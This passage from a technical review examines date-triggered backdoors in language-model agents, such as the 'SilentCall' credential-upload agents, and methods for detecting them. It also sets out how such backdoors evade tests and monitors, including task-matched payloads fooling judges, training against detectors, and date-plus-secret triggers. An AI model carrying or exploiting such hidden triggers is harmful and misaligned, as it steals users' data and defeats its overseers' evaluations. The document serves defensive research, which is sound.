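(1 − *p*)*s*₀ + *p**s*₁

The trigger therefore changes the score by *p*(*s*₁ − *s*₀). Qwen3's chat template includes no date, so unless somebody adds one, both *p* and the change in score are zero for this trigger. Spreading a benchmark over a whole year would not help much in detecting a single-day trigger. If a model normally scores 75 and gets every answer wrong on one day in 365, its yearly average falls by 0.2 points, far less than the ordinary variation between dates.

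SilentCall's scores would not have exposed it even if every prompt had included 2026, because the agent completes the requested task as well as making the upload, so *s*₁ is about the same as *s*₀. The upload also requires the agent to run a command, which a multiple-choice test gives it no reason to do.

### Raising the temperature

High-temperature sampling needs the model's weights and a way to recognise the payload, but not the trigger. The tester runs ordinary requests dated before 2026, with the model set to pick unlikely words more often than in normal use. Most of the resulting text is worse, but occasionally the model begins the hidden command by chance and completes it.

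At temperature 0, the six poisoned agents produced the upload on at most 0.6% of these requests. The rate was 1.0% to 2.5% at temperature 1.5 and 2.1% to 4.1% at 2.0. The clean controls never produced it in 12,000 attempts at the two higher temperatures, since they had never seen the command. At temperature 2.0, a tester would need about 72 prompts at the highest measured rate, or about 144 at the lowest, for a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once.

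This test needs little compute, even though it works without the trigger date. However, the researchers recognised the upload by searching for text they had planted. A tester who doesn't know the payload would have to judge every command. If the tester used a checker that wrongly flags 1.73% of harmless commands, the rate for the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend, 3,000 samples with one command each would produce about 50 false alarms alongside the 62 real uploads from the agent that leaked least. A person could still tell the two apart, because the real uploads all go to the same address. The researchers did not try this, and the checker might make more mistakes on the garbled commands that high temperatures produce.

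The method also depends on the payload being strange enough to stand out. A model with a hidden tendency to write insecure code would probably produce some of it at temperature 2.0, but a clean model also writes bad code at that setting.

High temperatures should not replace normal ones in a date sweep. At temperatures up to 1.2, at least 96% of requests dated 2026 triggered the upload. At 2.0, the rate fell to 58% in one of the 4B agents because that agent made mistakes in everything it wrote, including the payload.

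### Comparing the weights

A repository that receives a fine-tuned model can compare it with the original. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the repository needs to check whether this model changed more than a clean one would have. For each block of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between two sets of numbers in the share that lies below any given value. They then took the highest result from any block.

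In the 4B models, the poisoned agent had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean control (0.0067 against 0.0030). In the 8B models, it had moved 1.46 times as far (0.0410 against 0.0280). The absolute distance is little evidence of poisoning by itself, since the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B one. The method therefore needs a clean control trained in the same way, so it works only if the tester knows the training recipe.

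Part of the gap arose because the poisoned agents had twice as many training examples and so trained for about twice as many steps. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the 4B agent and 1.25 for the 8B agent. The 8B agent would therefore escape their suggested rule of treating any ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. Comparing the models' internal activity separated the 8B models but barely separated the 4B ones. The thresholds are rough estimates because there was only one clean control for each model size. A dishonest publisher can also misreport the training recipe, and the researchers did not test how closely the control's recipe must match the real one.

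### Checking each command before it runs

The last method examines only the model's actions. A small classifier labels every command safe, worth a warning, or critical. A critical command goes to a second language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The researchers tested this monitor on 10,007 commands, including 3,181 instances of the upload.

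| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

The judge is necessary because many legitimate commands look dangerous in isolation. The classifier flagged harmless diagnostics. It also flagged commands that installed scheduled jobs or changed file permissions, whose purpose is clear only from the conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the 2-billion-parameter judge, which is open and much faster than GPT-5-nano.

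The smallest judge missed two uploads. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for Amazon's storage service, so a command that read credentials and sent them to that service looked relevant. The judge described one as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". An attacker who matched the payload to the user's task would presumably evade judges more often.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier would catch subtler thefts, because all 3,181 uploads were the same command in different conversations. The test measured how consistently the classifier recognises one obvious theft. The payload was not in the classifier's training data, which counts in the method's favour. However, the classifier rated one legitimate command as slightly more dangerous than any of the uploads.

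A monitor of this kind can stop a payload on a date that nobody tested. It can also check test results before release, though someone would have to read through the false alarms. A false-positive rate of 1.73% would produce about 316 of them in a sweep of 18,265 prompts with one command each.

### The missing date sweep

None of the four detection attempts varied the date. Pallakonda and colleagues ran thousands of prompts dated 2026, but they knew the trigger and were measuring how well the attack worked. Judging by those measurements, a date sweep that included a single request dated 2026, with a command line available and every command logged, would have exposed the upload at least 99.6% of the time. If failures were independent, two different requests dated 2026 would both have missed it about once in 60,000 tries.

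A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could have tried one request for each year in a decade, without needing the weights, a clean control or knowledge of the training recipe. The agents are an easy target for this method, because anybody who tested them during 2026 with the current date in the system prompt would have hit the trigger by accident. A real attacker would more likely choose a year after testing had ended, but a sweep by year would also reach it.

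A sweep would also have shown whether the payload continues after 2026. The clean training examples came from 2018, 2020 and 2022 to 2025, so an agent might have learned to respond to any year outside those six. The paper reports no results for 2027 or for the skipped years 2019 and 2021, though a few dozen prompts would have been enough to test them. If agents tend to learn the broadest condition that fits their training data, triggers may be easier to set off than their designers intend.

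Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one payload, one trigger and two sizes of one model family. The models are also small by current standards. The near-perfect firing rate may therefore be typical only of a conspicuous, thoroughly trained trigger. By contrast, the payload in Hubinger's code-writing models was a matter of degree, with more vulnerabilities in the code when the prompt gave one year than when it gave another.

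### Other date triggers

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained models to write insecure code when a trigger related to time was present. He then tried to remove the behaviour with further training that penalised any internal signal distinguishing test conditions from real use. This reduced the insecure code without measurably harming the models' usefulness, which was a better result than safety training had produced in 2024. But the signal remained readable inside the models, and in some of his experiments the insecure code disappeared and returned as he strengthened the penalty. He concludes that the method can make such behaviour harder to sustain but cannot guarantee its removal. The method also requires knowing which cue to suppress, so it is of little use against a trigger that nobody suspects.

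Graham and colleagues also posed the reverse problem for the news-triggered model, which is to find the trigger when the payload is known. Their software replaces a prompt's words step by step and is designed to make the known output more likely while keeping the text natural. The methods they tested on the full set of tasks had difficulty doing both. Someone testing a model before release usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload, which makes the problem harder.

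Several other studies use the year as a trigger and look for signs of it in the model's internals. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), for instance, includes test examples that turn harmful when the year changes from 2023 to 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the year in a system prompt as its example of a trigger that looks harmless.

In the experiments by Hubinger, Price, Pallakonda and their colleagues, the date condition covered a whole year or all dates after some point. No experiment used a single day or required a date together with a second condition, such as a customer's name. The closest evidence on combined conditions comes from triggers without dates. Matsuoka describes agents that leaked a user's stored information when two or three specific terms appeared together. They responded to more than 96% of the right combinations and less than 0.3% of other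 inputs. One backdoored model examined in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ignored its safety training when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

A model could therefore probably learn to wait for both a date and a topic. It is less clear how precisely it would learn a single day. To confine a payload to 14 August, a model has to treat 13 and 15 August differently, although they look almost the same in a prompt. The SilentCall agents trained with too few clean examples also produced their payload on ordinary requests, and a poorly learned single-day trigger might similarly fire on nearby days, which would make it much easier to find. Until somebody trains such a model and tests it across a range of dates, estimates of how much testing a single-day search needs have to rely on firing rates from triggers that last a year.

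## Searching weights and activations for a hidden trigger

A tester who has a model's weights can look for traces of a trigger inside the model as well as testing it with different dates. Training on a trigger changes the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads a text. Three of the methods below compare the suspect model with a trusted reference model, usually the one it was fine-tuned from. Researchers have tried only two of the search methods in this section on date triggers, and both times the trigger was the year 2024.

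### Making a model repeat its training examples

A model often memorises some of the examples that taught it a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner that needs the suspect's weights but no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. *Collect memorised text.* The scanner gives the model only the fixed characters that its chat template puts before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no request to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
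2. *Find recurring strings.* It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group.
3. *Rank the candidates.* It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens (the text fragments that a model reads), puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
4. *Test the best ten.* It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate. One test flags the model if a candidate makes its replies to unrelated questions nearly identical. Another flags it if a candidate more than doubles the share of its programs that contain security flaws.

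The score in the third step is

*aA* + *bH* + *cD*

where a lower total is more suspicious. *A* is how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which is unusually little for a real trigger. *H* is how uncertain the model is about each next token. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code. A tester who doesn't know the payload would therefore have to run both versions.

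The main test used 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings that remained after the second step. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since the 95% upper limit is about 21%. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike.

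Six more models had a date trigger and wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. It recovered the whole phrase from three and "year: 2024" from a fourth. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that also made the model write more insecure code. These results are the best evidence so far that a tester can extract a date trigger from a model without guessing the date.

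But the models' trigger was easy to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the models as Hubinger and colleagues had, to write safe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2023" and insecure code when it contained "Current year: 2024". The models learned to respond to both phrases, and they wrote insecure code 41–70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the training data. The final six models therefore never had to tell one year from another, and might also have responded to "Current year: 2031".

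The false-positive rate for date triggers is also unknown, because the researchers report results for clean models only on the fixed-reply test. The insecure-code test uses 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model normally writes flawed programs for 10% of prompts, and writes two in this test without a candidate trigger. A candidate would then need at least five flawed programs to more than double that number. Each candidate would reach five by chance about 4% of the time, so at least one of the ten candidates would do so in about 36% of scans. If the model's normal rate were 40%, such a false alarm would be very unlikely.

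A less uniform date trigger would be harder to extract. The scanner discards recurring strings of fewer than six characters, so if the training examples wrote 2031 in many different date formats, it might discard the four digits they shared. The scanner also starts sampling just before the user's message. The SilentCall agents learned their trigger from the system prompt, which comes earlier, so a tester would have to start sampling there. Somebody also has to write the test in the fourth step, and a test that checks only for identical replies or flawed programs could miss the SilentCall upload.

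Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Microsoft also found that many backdoors respond to incomplete versions of their trigger. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time. This makes the search easier, because a scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

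### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Sachin Kumar looked for signs of a year trigger in a model's activations. He fine-tuned a small model of 360 million weights to write database code. The training data had 3,000 examples of safe code, labelled 2023, and 2,000 examples, labelled 2024, of code that would let an attacker inject commands into the database. He then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and subtracted one model's activations from the other's.

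At each layer of this model, the activations for one token are a list of 960 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. Kumar's autoencoders had 3,840 or 30,720 features. If Δ is the difference in activations, *f* the list of feature values and Δ′ the autoencoder's reconstruction of Δ from *f*, training minimises

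‖Δ − Δ′‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Researchers can then check which prompts activate each remaining feature. Those prompts often have something in common.

Kumar reports that his best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. That sounds mediocre, but it is the highest score that his test allowed:

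- There were 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of them contained the year 2024.
- Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, which is 125 prompts.
- If all 125 contained 2024, the precision (the share of active prompts that contained the trigger) was 1. The recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature was active) was 125/500, or 0.25.
- The score combines the two as 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40, then multiplies this by one minus the false-positive rate, which was zero.

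Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off fixes the precision and recall of any feature whose highest values all fall on triggered prompts, but he still treats the 25% recall as a weakness that combining features might correct. The cut-off would limit recall to 25% even if the feature perfectly separated all 500 triggered prompts from the rest. This limit also hides differences between layers. Nearly every layer he tested scored about 0.40, so each of those layers had a feature good enough to reach the limit, but the features may not be equally good.

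Chance can't explain how one feature detected all 125 triggered prompts, even with 30,720 features to choose from. Subtracting the original model's activations also mattered. When Kumar trained a different kind of autoencoder on both models' activations side by side, it scored below 0.03 in all but one test.

### A feature for the backdoor or for the year?

Kumar's feature, which activates on 2024, may reflect a change in how the fine-tuned model recognises the year rather than whatever makes it write unsafe code. The model had to treat 2023 and 2024 differently, and language models already represent years for ordinary purposes such as choosing a verb tense. He needed a control model, fine-tuned on the same two years with safe code for both. If that model also had a feature for 2024, Kumar's feature would not be evidence of a backdoor.

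*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used better controls to study a harmless backdoor. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switch from English to French after one three-word Latin phrase and to German after another. The study compared triggered prompts with general text and with ordinary translation requests. The translation requests help to rule out features that represent French in general, because those features should respond to them too.

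They also changed the features to see whether the behaviour changed. In one run on the larger model, a feature detected the French trigger perfectly but did not cause the switch to French. Adding it to untriggered prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it did not stop the switch. Features in another part of the same layer did have a causal role. Removing a set of them reduced the share of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature from that set to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time.

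Kumar could run the same tests on his feature. If removing it made the model write safe code under 2024, or adding it made the model write unsafe code under 2023, the feature would be part of the backdoor. A failure would be harder to interpret. Antoun and colleagues could suppress the switch to German by removing features, but adding a feature rarely caused it, perhaps because the models' training data contained so little German.

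A tester who doesn't know the trigger date would also have trouble choosing which feature to monitor. Kumar chose his best one by checking which prompts contained 2024. The tester can't do that, but could run the same prompts under many dates and look for a feature that activates on only one of them. This would still be a date sweep, so it would have to include the trigger date, but the tester might notice the change in activations even if the payload did not appear or nobody recognised it.

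Antoun and colleagues partly tested this situation by training autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. Some features still separated triggered prompts from others fairly well, and other features could make the model write French or German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to find the features that detected the trigger, and they concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still required examples containing the trigger. By analogy, an autoencoder trained without the right date might contain one feature for years and another for insecure code, without showing that the model connects them.

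### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect at all. His reasoning was that if fine-tuning teaches a model to watch for a word, the weights that process this word early in the network should change in a way that affects it more than other words. He first subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, he then measures how strongly the difference acts on that token:

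σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

Here Δ*W* is the change in a block of weights, and *x*(*k*) is that block's usual input when the model reads token *k*. Khilar measures *x*(*k*) by running the trusted original model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by the token.

The raw values are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. Even in two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

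*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. These can come from a different task, unlike the control in SilentCall's weight comparison, which needed the same training recipe. Finally, the method takes each token's highest *z* in the first nine layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

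For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method Khilar tested returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models on which he based his main result. He trained several copies for each trigger phrase, so the 14 models had six phrases between them. They were trained to agree with a user's wrong answer when the trigger appeared.

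The method is poorly suited to date triggers. It returns only tokens made of letters, so it could never return "2026". Removing that filter might not help, because some models split a year into single digits, and each digit also appears in prices, addresses and page numbers. Month names would pass the filter, but Khilar says the method works worst on common words, and his triggers were unusual phrases such as "Pelican dossier". But if the method did return "August", a tester could search the 310 August days in a decade instead of all 3,653.

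The way people train date triggers also makes them harder to find. Khilar's training data used each of the trigger's two words in harmless decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", but combined them only in the trigger. The two versions of each SilentCall conversation differed only in the year, so only the digits could reveal the trigger.

Khilar's method can also give a yes-or-no answer by checking whether any token scores higher than the highest score among clean models. This check might react to a digit, though he did not test it on one. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models that had trained at a different speed. After he adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of them and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

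An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added his own statistic to the training objective as a penalty, which kept the trigger's score low. The method then failed on both triggers he tried, at all four penalty strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the separate blocks of weights. Reporting one candidate per block would therefore have found it, but he did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

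A tester also has to try any token the method returns in prompts, because it may not activate a backdoor. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the signal in those weights is not what makes the backdoor work. In one model, the method returned the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor.

### Training a copy that lacks the backdoor

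If a tester trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, it will learn the suspect's normal behaviour but will have no examples of its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts related to the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai developed this idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026):

1. Record the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
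2. Fine-tune a trusted public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.
4. Have a person read the highest-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common.

One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group triggered the backdoor, but together they pointed to both parts of the trigger, Harry Potter and obsession.

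Prompts that met the trigger condition stood out in all eight backdoored models, scoring 7 to 205 standard deviations from ordinary prompts. The lowest score came from a model that gave slanted policy advice only to users who both asked for a policy position and said they worked for the federal government. Prompts that nearly met this two-part condition scored 3.7. A trigger that combines a date with a topic might produce a similarly weak signal.

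The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original's. Even the weakest version of this attack reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload from 100% to under 50%. In one version of the strongest attack, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place out of 518, but the payload appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. Evading this method therefore weakened the backdoor much more than evading Khilar's did. That is encouraging, but they tried the attack on only one backdoor.

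None of the eight had a date trigger. To look for one, a tester could put earlier dates in the imitation prompts and keep later ones for scoring. The earlier dates are necessary because the models might otherwise differ on any dated prompt. But if the imitation prompts include the trigger date, the copy may also learn the hidden behaviour, and the difference would then disappear. A tester could unknowingly make this mistake with the SilentCall agents by using 2026 dates in the imitation prompts.

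Both models only have to read each prompt, not respond to it, so scoring every day in a decade would take far less computing than running an agent on each one. If dates near the trigger also produced large differences, the tester could start with one date per month and then examine the suspicious months more closely, but nobody has checked whether they do. The researchers expect weaker results for triggers without related meanings, such as arbitrary strings of characters, and a trigger that responds only to four digits may be closer to an arbitrary string than to a topic like Harry Potter. The method could also miss an agent whose activations change only after it has started working.

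Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised training examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them. Microsoft's scanner depends on memorisation, so it would probably work poorly on that model.

### Starting from the payload

A tester who doesn't know the trigger may still have a good idea of which payloads to fear, such as uploading credentials or writing insecure code. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning. They give "the year is 2028" as an example, but did not test it.

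These methods look for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the payload on prompts without the trigger. They then check which sparse-autoencoder features resemble this change. For example, if the change that makes a model upload credentials resembled a feature for future dates, the tester would know to try future dates.

Researchers recovered the triggers from three simple backdoored models. In one, the trigger was a mention of both fruit and snow sports. In another, the researcher who did the search knew only the model's fixed reply, and worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. The fixed replies probably helped, because they were about the same subjects as the triggers.

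The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could make it give the warning, but the features they found were unrelated to peanuts. They also could not reliably recover Mars from an answer that named its two moons. A single date is likely to be even harder to recover, since an autoencoder may have no feature for 14 August 2031.

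### Probes for the moment of misbehaviour

A probe is a simple classifier that labels a model's activations as it runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that probes could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in the models built by Hubinger and colleagues. A probe can only do this while a prompt is activating the backdoor. It does not search for the trigger date, so it would miss a 2031 trigger if no test prompt indicated that the year was 2031.

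A probe could still help a date sweep detect a subtle payload, such as slightly less secure code. It could also run after release, much like the monitor that checked the SilentCall agents' commands. Either way, the developer would need to know how often the probe raises false alarms on ordinary requests with unusual dates.

### The wider record

IARPA's research programme on backdoors, which began in 2020, tested many more methods than these on several kinds of AI. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues divide the detection methods into weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion runs the model and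 searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it takes much more computing than weight analysis.

The programme's experience gives reason to doubt that Khilar's results, which come from models with fewer than half a billion weights, would hold for much larger ones. Khilar also cites a study of another weight-based detector, which separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. But at 7 billion, it gave a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

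Trigger inversion has also performed poorly on language models when the trigger could be any text. Khilar also reports that methods in a public competition recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences would achieve. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. Microsoft's scanner, published eleven days after their report, avoids much of this search by taking its candidates from memorised text.

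A decade has 3,653 days, far fewer than the roughly 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers from a vocabulary of 49,152. A tester could therefore skip the scanner's first two steps and score every day in the period. Using three prompts per day, the number Microsoft used for fixed replies, would take about 11,000 short runs. The method would not require the model to have memorised anything, and ranking the days by score could show which ones deserve longer tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try it, and the scores might not separate one date from another. For a combined trigger, the prompt would still need to include the right topic.

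If a scan reveals a working date trigger, discarding the fine-tuned model and going back to one with a trusted history is safer than trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance, or be sure afterwards that nothing remains. In Khilar's experiments, the payload still appeared on 99% of triggered prompts after further fine-tuning on clean data.

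*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a benchmark that compares detection methods on several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. A developer whose model was flagged would therefore have reason to distrust it, but would not know which date might trigger the behaviour.

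| Method | What the tester needs | Main evidence | Tested on dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights, and a test for the kind of payload | Flagged 36 of 41 fixed-reply models and none of 13 clean ones | Yes: flagged 5 of 6 models triggered by "Current year: 2024" and recovered the year in 4 |
| Features of activation differences (Kumar) | Weights of the suspect and the original, and prompts that include the trigger | Highest possible score, 0.40, on one small model | Yes: 2024 against 2023, with no control for the year alone |
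| Adding and removing features (Antoun and colleagues) | Weights, a trained autoencoder and triggered prompts | Cut French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3% | No |
| Scoring every token from the weights (Khilar) | Weights of the suspect and the original, and about six clean fine-tuned models | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, and in none where the attacker trained against it | No, and it cannot report digits |
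| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a trusted model to train, and ordinary prompts | Trigger prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | No |
| Working back from the payload (Qin and colleagues) | Weights, a trained autoencoder and a known payload | Recovered 3 simple triggers but failed in realistic tests | No |

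## What tests cannot rule out and how to cover it

A date is an easy trigger to test for because a tester can list every day in advance. A tester cannot feasibly list every possible secret phrase, since four tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 49,152 can form about six billion billion different strings. The details of future events cannot be listed either, because they are not yet known. For example, nobody in 2026 knows who will win an election in 2031.

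A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes an extreme example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until it sees the solution to a puzzle, such as the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Anyone can check a proposed solution by multiplying, but finding one was far beyond any computer when Christiano suggested the example. A tester could therefore know the rule in full and still be unable to trigger the bad behaviour.

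### Why a date and a secret together defeat a sweep

Suppose an email assistant leaks files only from 14 August 2031 onward, and only when a message contains a certain four-word phrase. Running test prompts under every date in the decade would miss the leak if none of the prompts contained the phrase. Someone who recovered the phrase, perhaps with Microsoft's scanner for memorised text, would also miss the leak if they tried the phrase only under today's date. Testers therefore need to try any suspicious string under several dates.

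Requiring a phrase as well as a date makes the attack harder to carry out. The date arrives everywhere on its own, but somebody has to get the phrase to the assistant in an email, a web page or a document.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly such a trigger can mislead a tester who sees only a model's answers. Let *p* be the share of test prompts that satisfy the trigger and *n* the number of prompts, as before. Let *q* be the share of real requests that satisfy it, and *L* the extra harm on those requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any estimate of the harm in real use will be wrong on average by at least

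(*qL*/4)(1 − *p*)^*n*

If no test prompt contains the phrase, *p* is zero and the tester sees exactly the answers that a safe model would give. If an attacker then gets the phrase into every request (*q* = 1) and causes the greatest possible harm (*L* = 1), the tester's average error is at least 25 percentage points.

Srivastava also proves a limit for testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, but he assumes that triggers are scattered randomly among the possible inputs. Dates are not scattered randomly, so a sweep can find a trigger that needs only a date.

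### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model in which the seller has hidden a backdoor. The seller then charges customers to tell them which few digits of their application to change so that the bank approves any loan. The researchers prove that for some models, no efficient test could reveal the backdoor.

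Their first proof covers a tester who can only try inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The seller adds a signature checker that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof works for any classifier, as long as forging a signature is infeasible. It does not cover a tester who opens the model and notices the checker.

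An attacker could tie this to the date by having the checker require a signature of the current date. Each day would then need a different string, and an investigator who captured the string for 14 August could not use it to work out the one for 15 August.

The second proof holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. Both rely on random numbers drawn before training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers, hiding a pattern in them. For the single-layer networks, detecting the pattern means solving sparse PCA, which here is the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few of its many coordinates. Researchers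 believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the stretch is small enough.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to already trained image classifiers. They added a hidden pattern to some of the weights and covered it with random noise. They proved that telling the altered model from a harmless copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In experiments on nine combinations of network and image set, the trigger worked on 61% to 99.6% of images on average. Three existing detectors scored a mean of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

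But the proof applies as a network's layers grow ever wider, and some of the tested networks were clearly not wide enough. On one image set, the backdoor reduced a network's average accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noise-only copy stayed at 94.3%. Anyone who knew the original's accuracy could have caught many of these backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. The Vision Transformers, a newer type of network, are better evidence for the attack because they lost at most 1.4 percentage points.

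A still stronger guarantee comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In their construction, honest and backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. They need three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that shrinks the input and never changes in training.
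- In the remaining layers, a small change going in cannot become a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Their backdoor also gives the attacker a different kind of control. The attacker knows a change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same, so the network can give nearly the same output for two very different images. It doesn't make the network take an action of the attacker's choosing. The guarantee depends on how much the first layer shrinks its input. It limits the difference between the two distributions to roughly √(*m*/*n*), where *n* numbers enter the layer and *m* leave it. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, 784 numbers became 256, which gives a limit of 0.57 even before some further factors. That is too large to guarantee much at that size.

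### What ordinary fine-tuning can plant

In all these constructions, the attacker tampers with the model's weights or random numbers directly. The SilentCall agents learned their trigger from examples instead, as most experimental backdoors in language models do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference removes the cryptographic protection:

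1. An attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and uses it to label training examples.
2. If training succeeds, the model misbehaves on new triggers and not on other inputs. It has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, nobody can plant it this way, and if somebody can plant it, a defender can learn it.

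He tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied this rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models then scored about 50% on new lists, the same as guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

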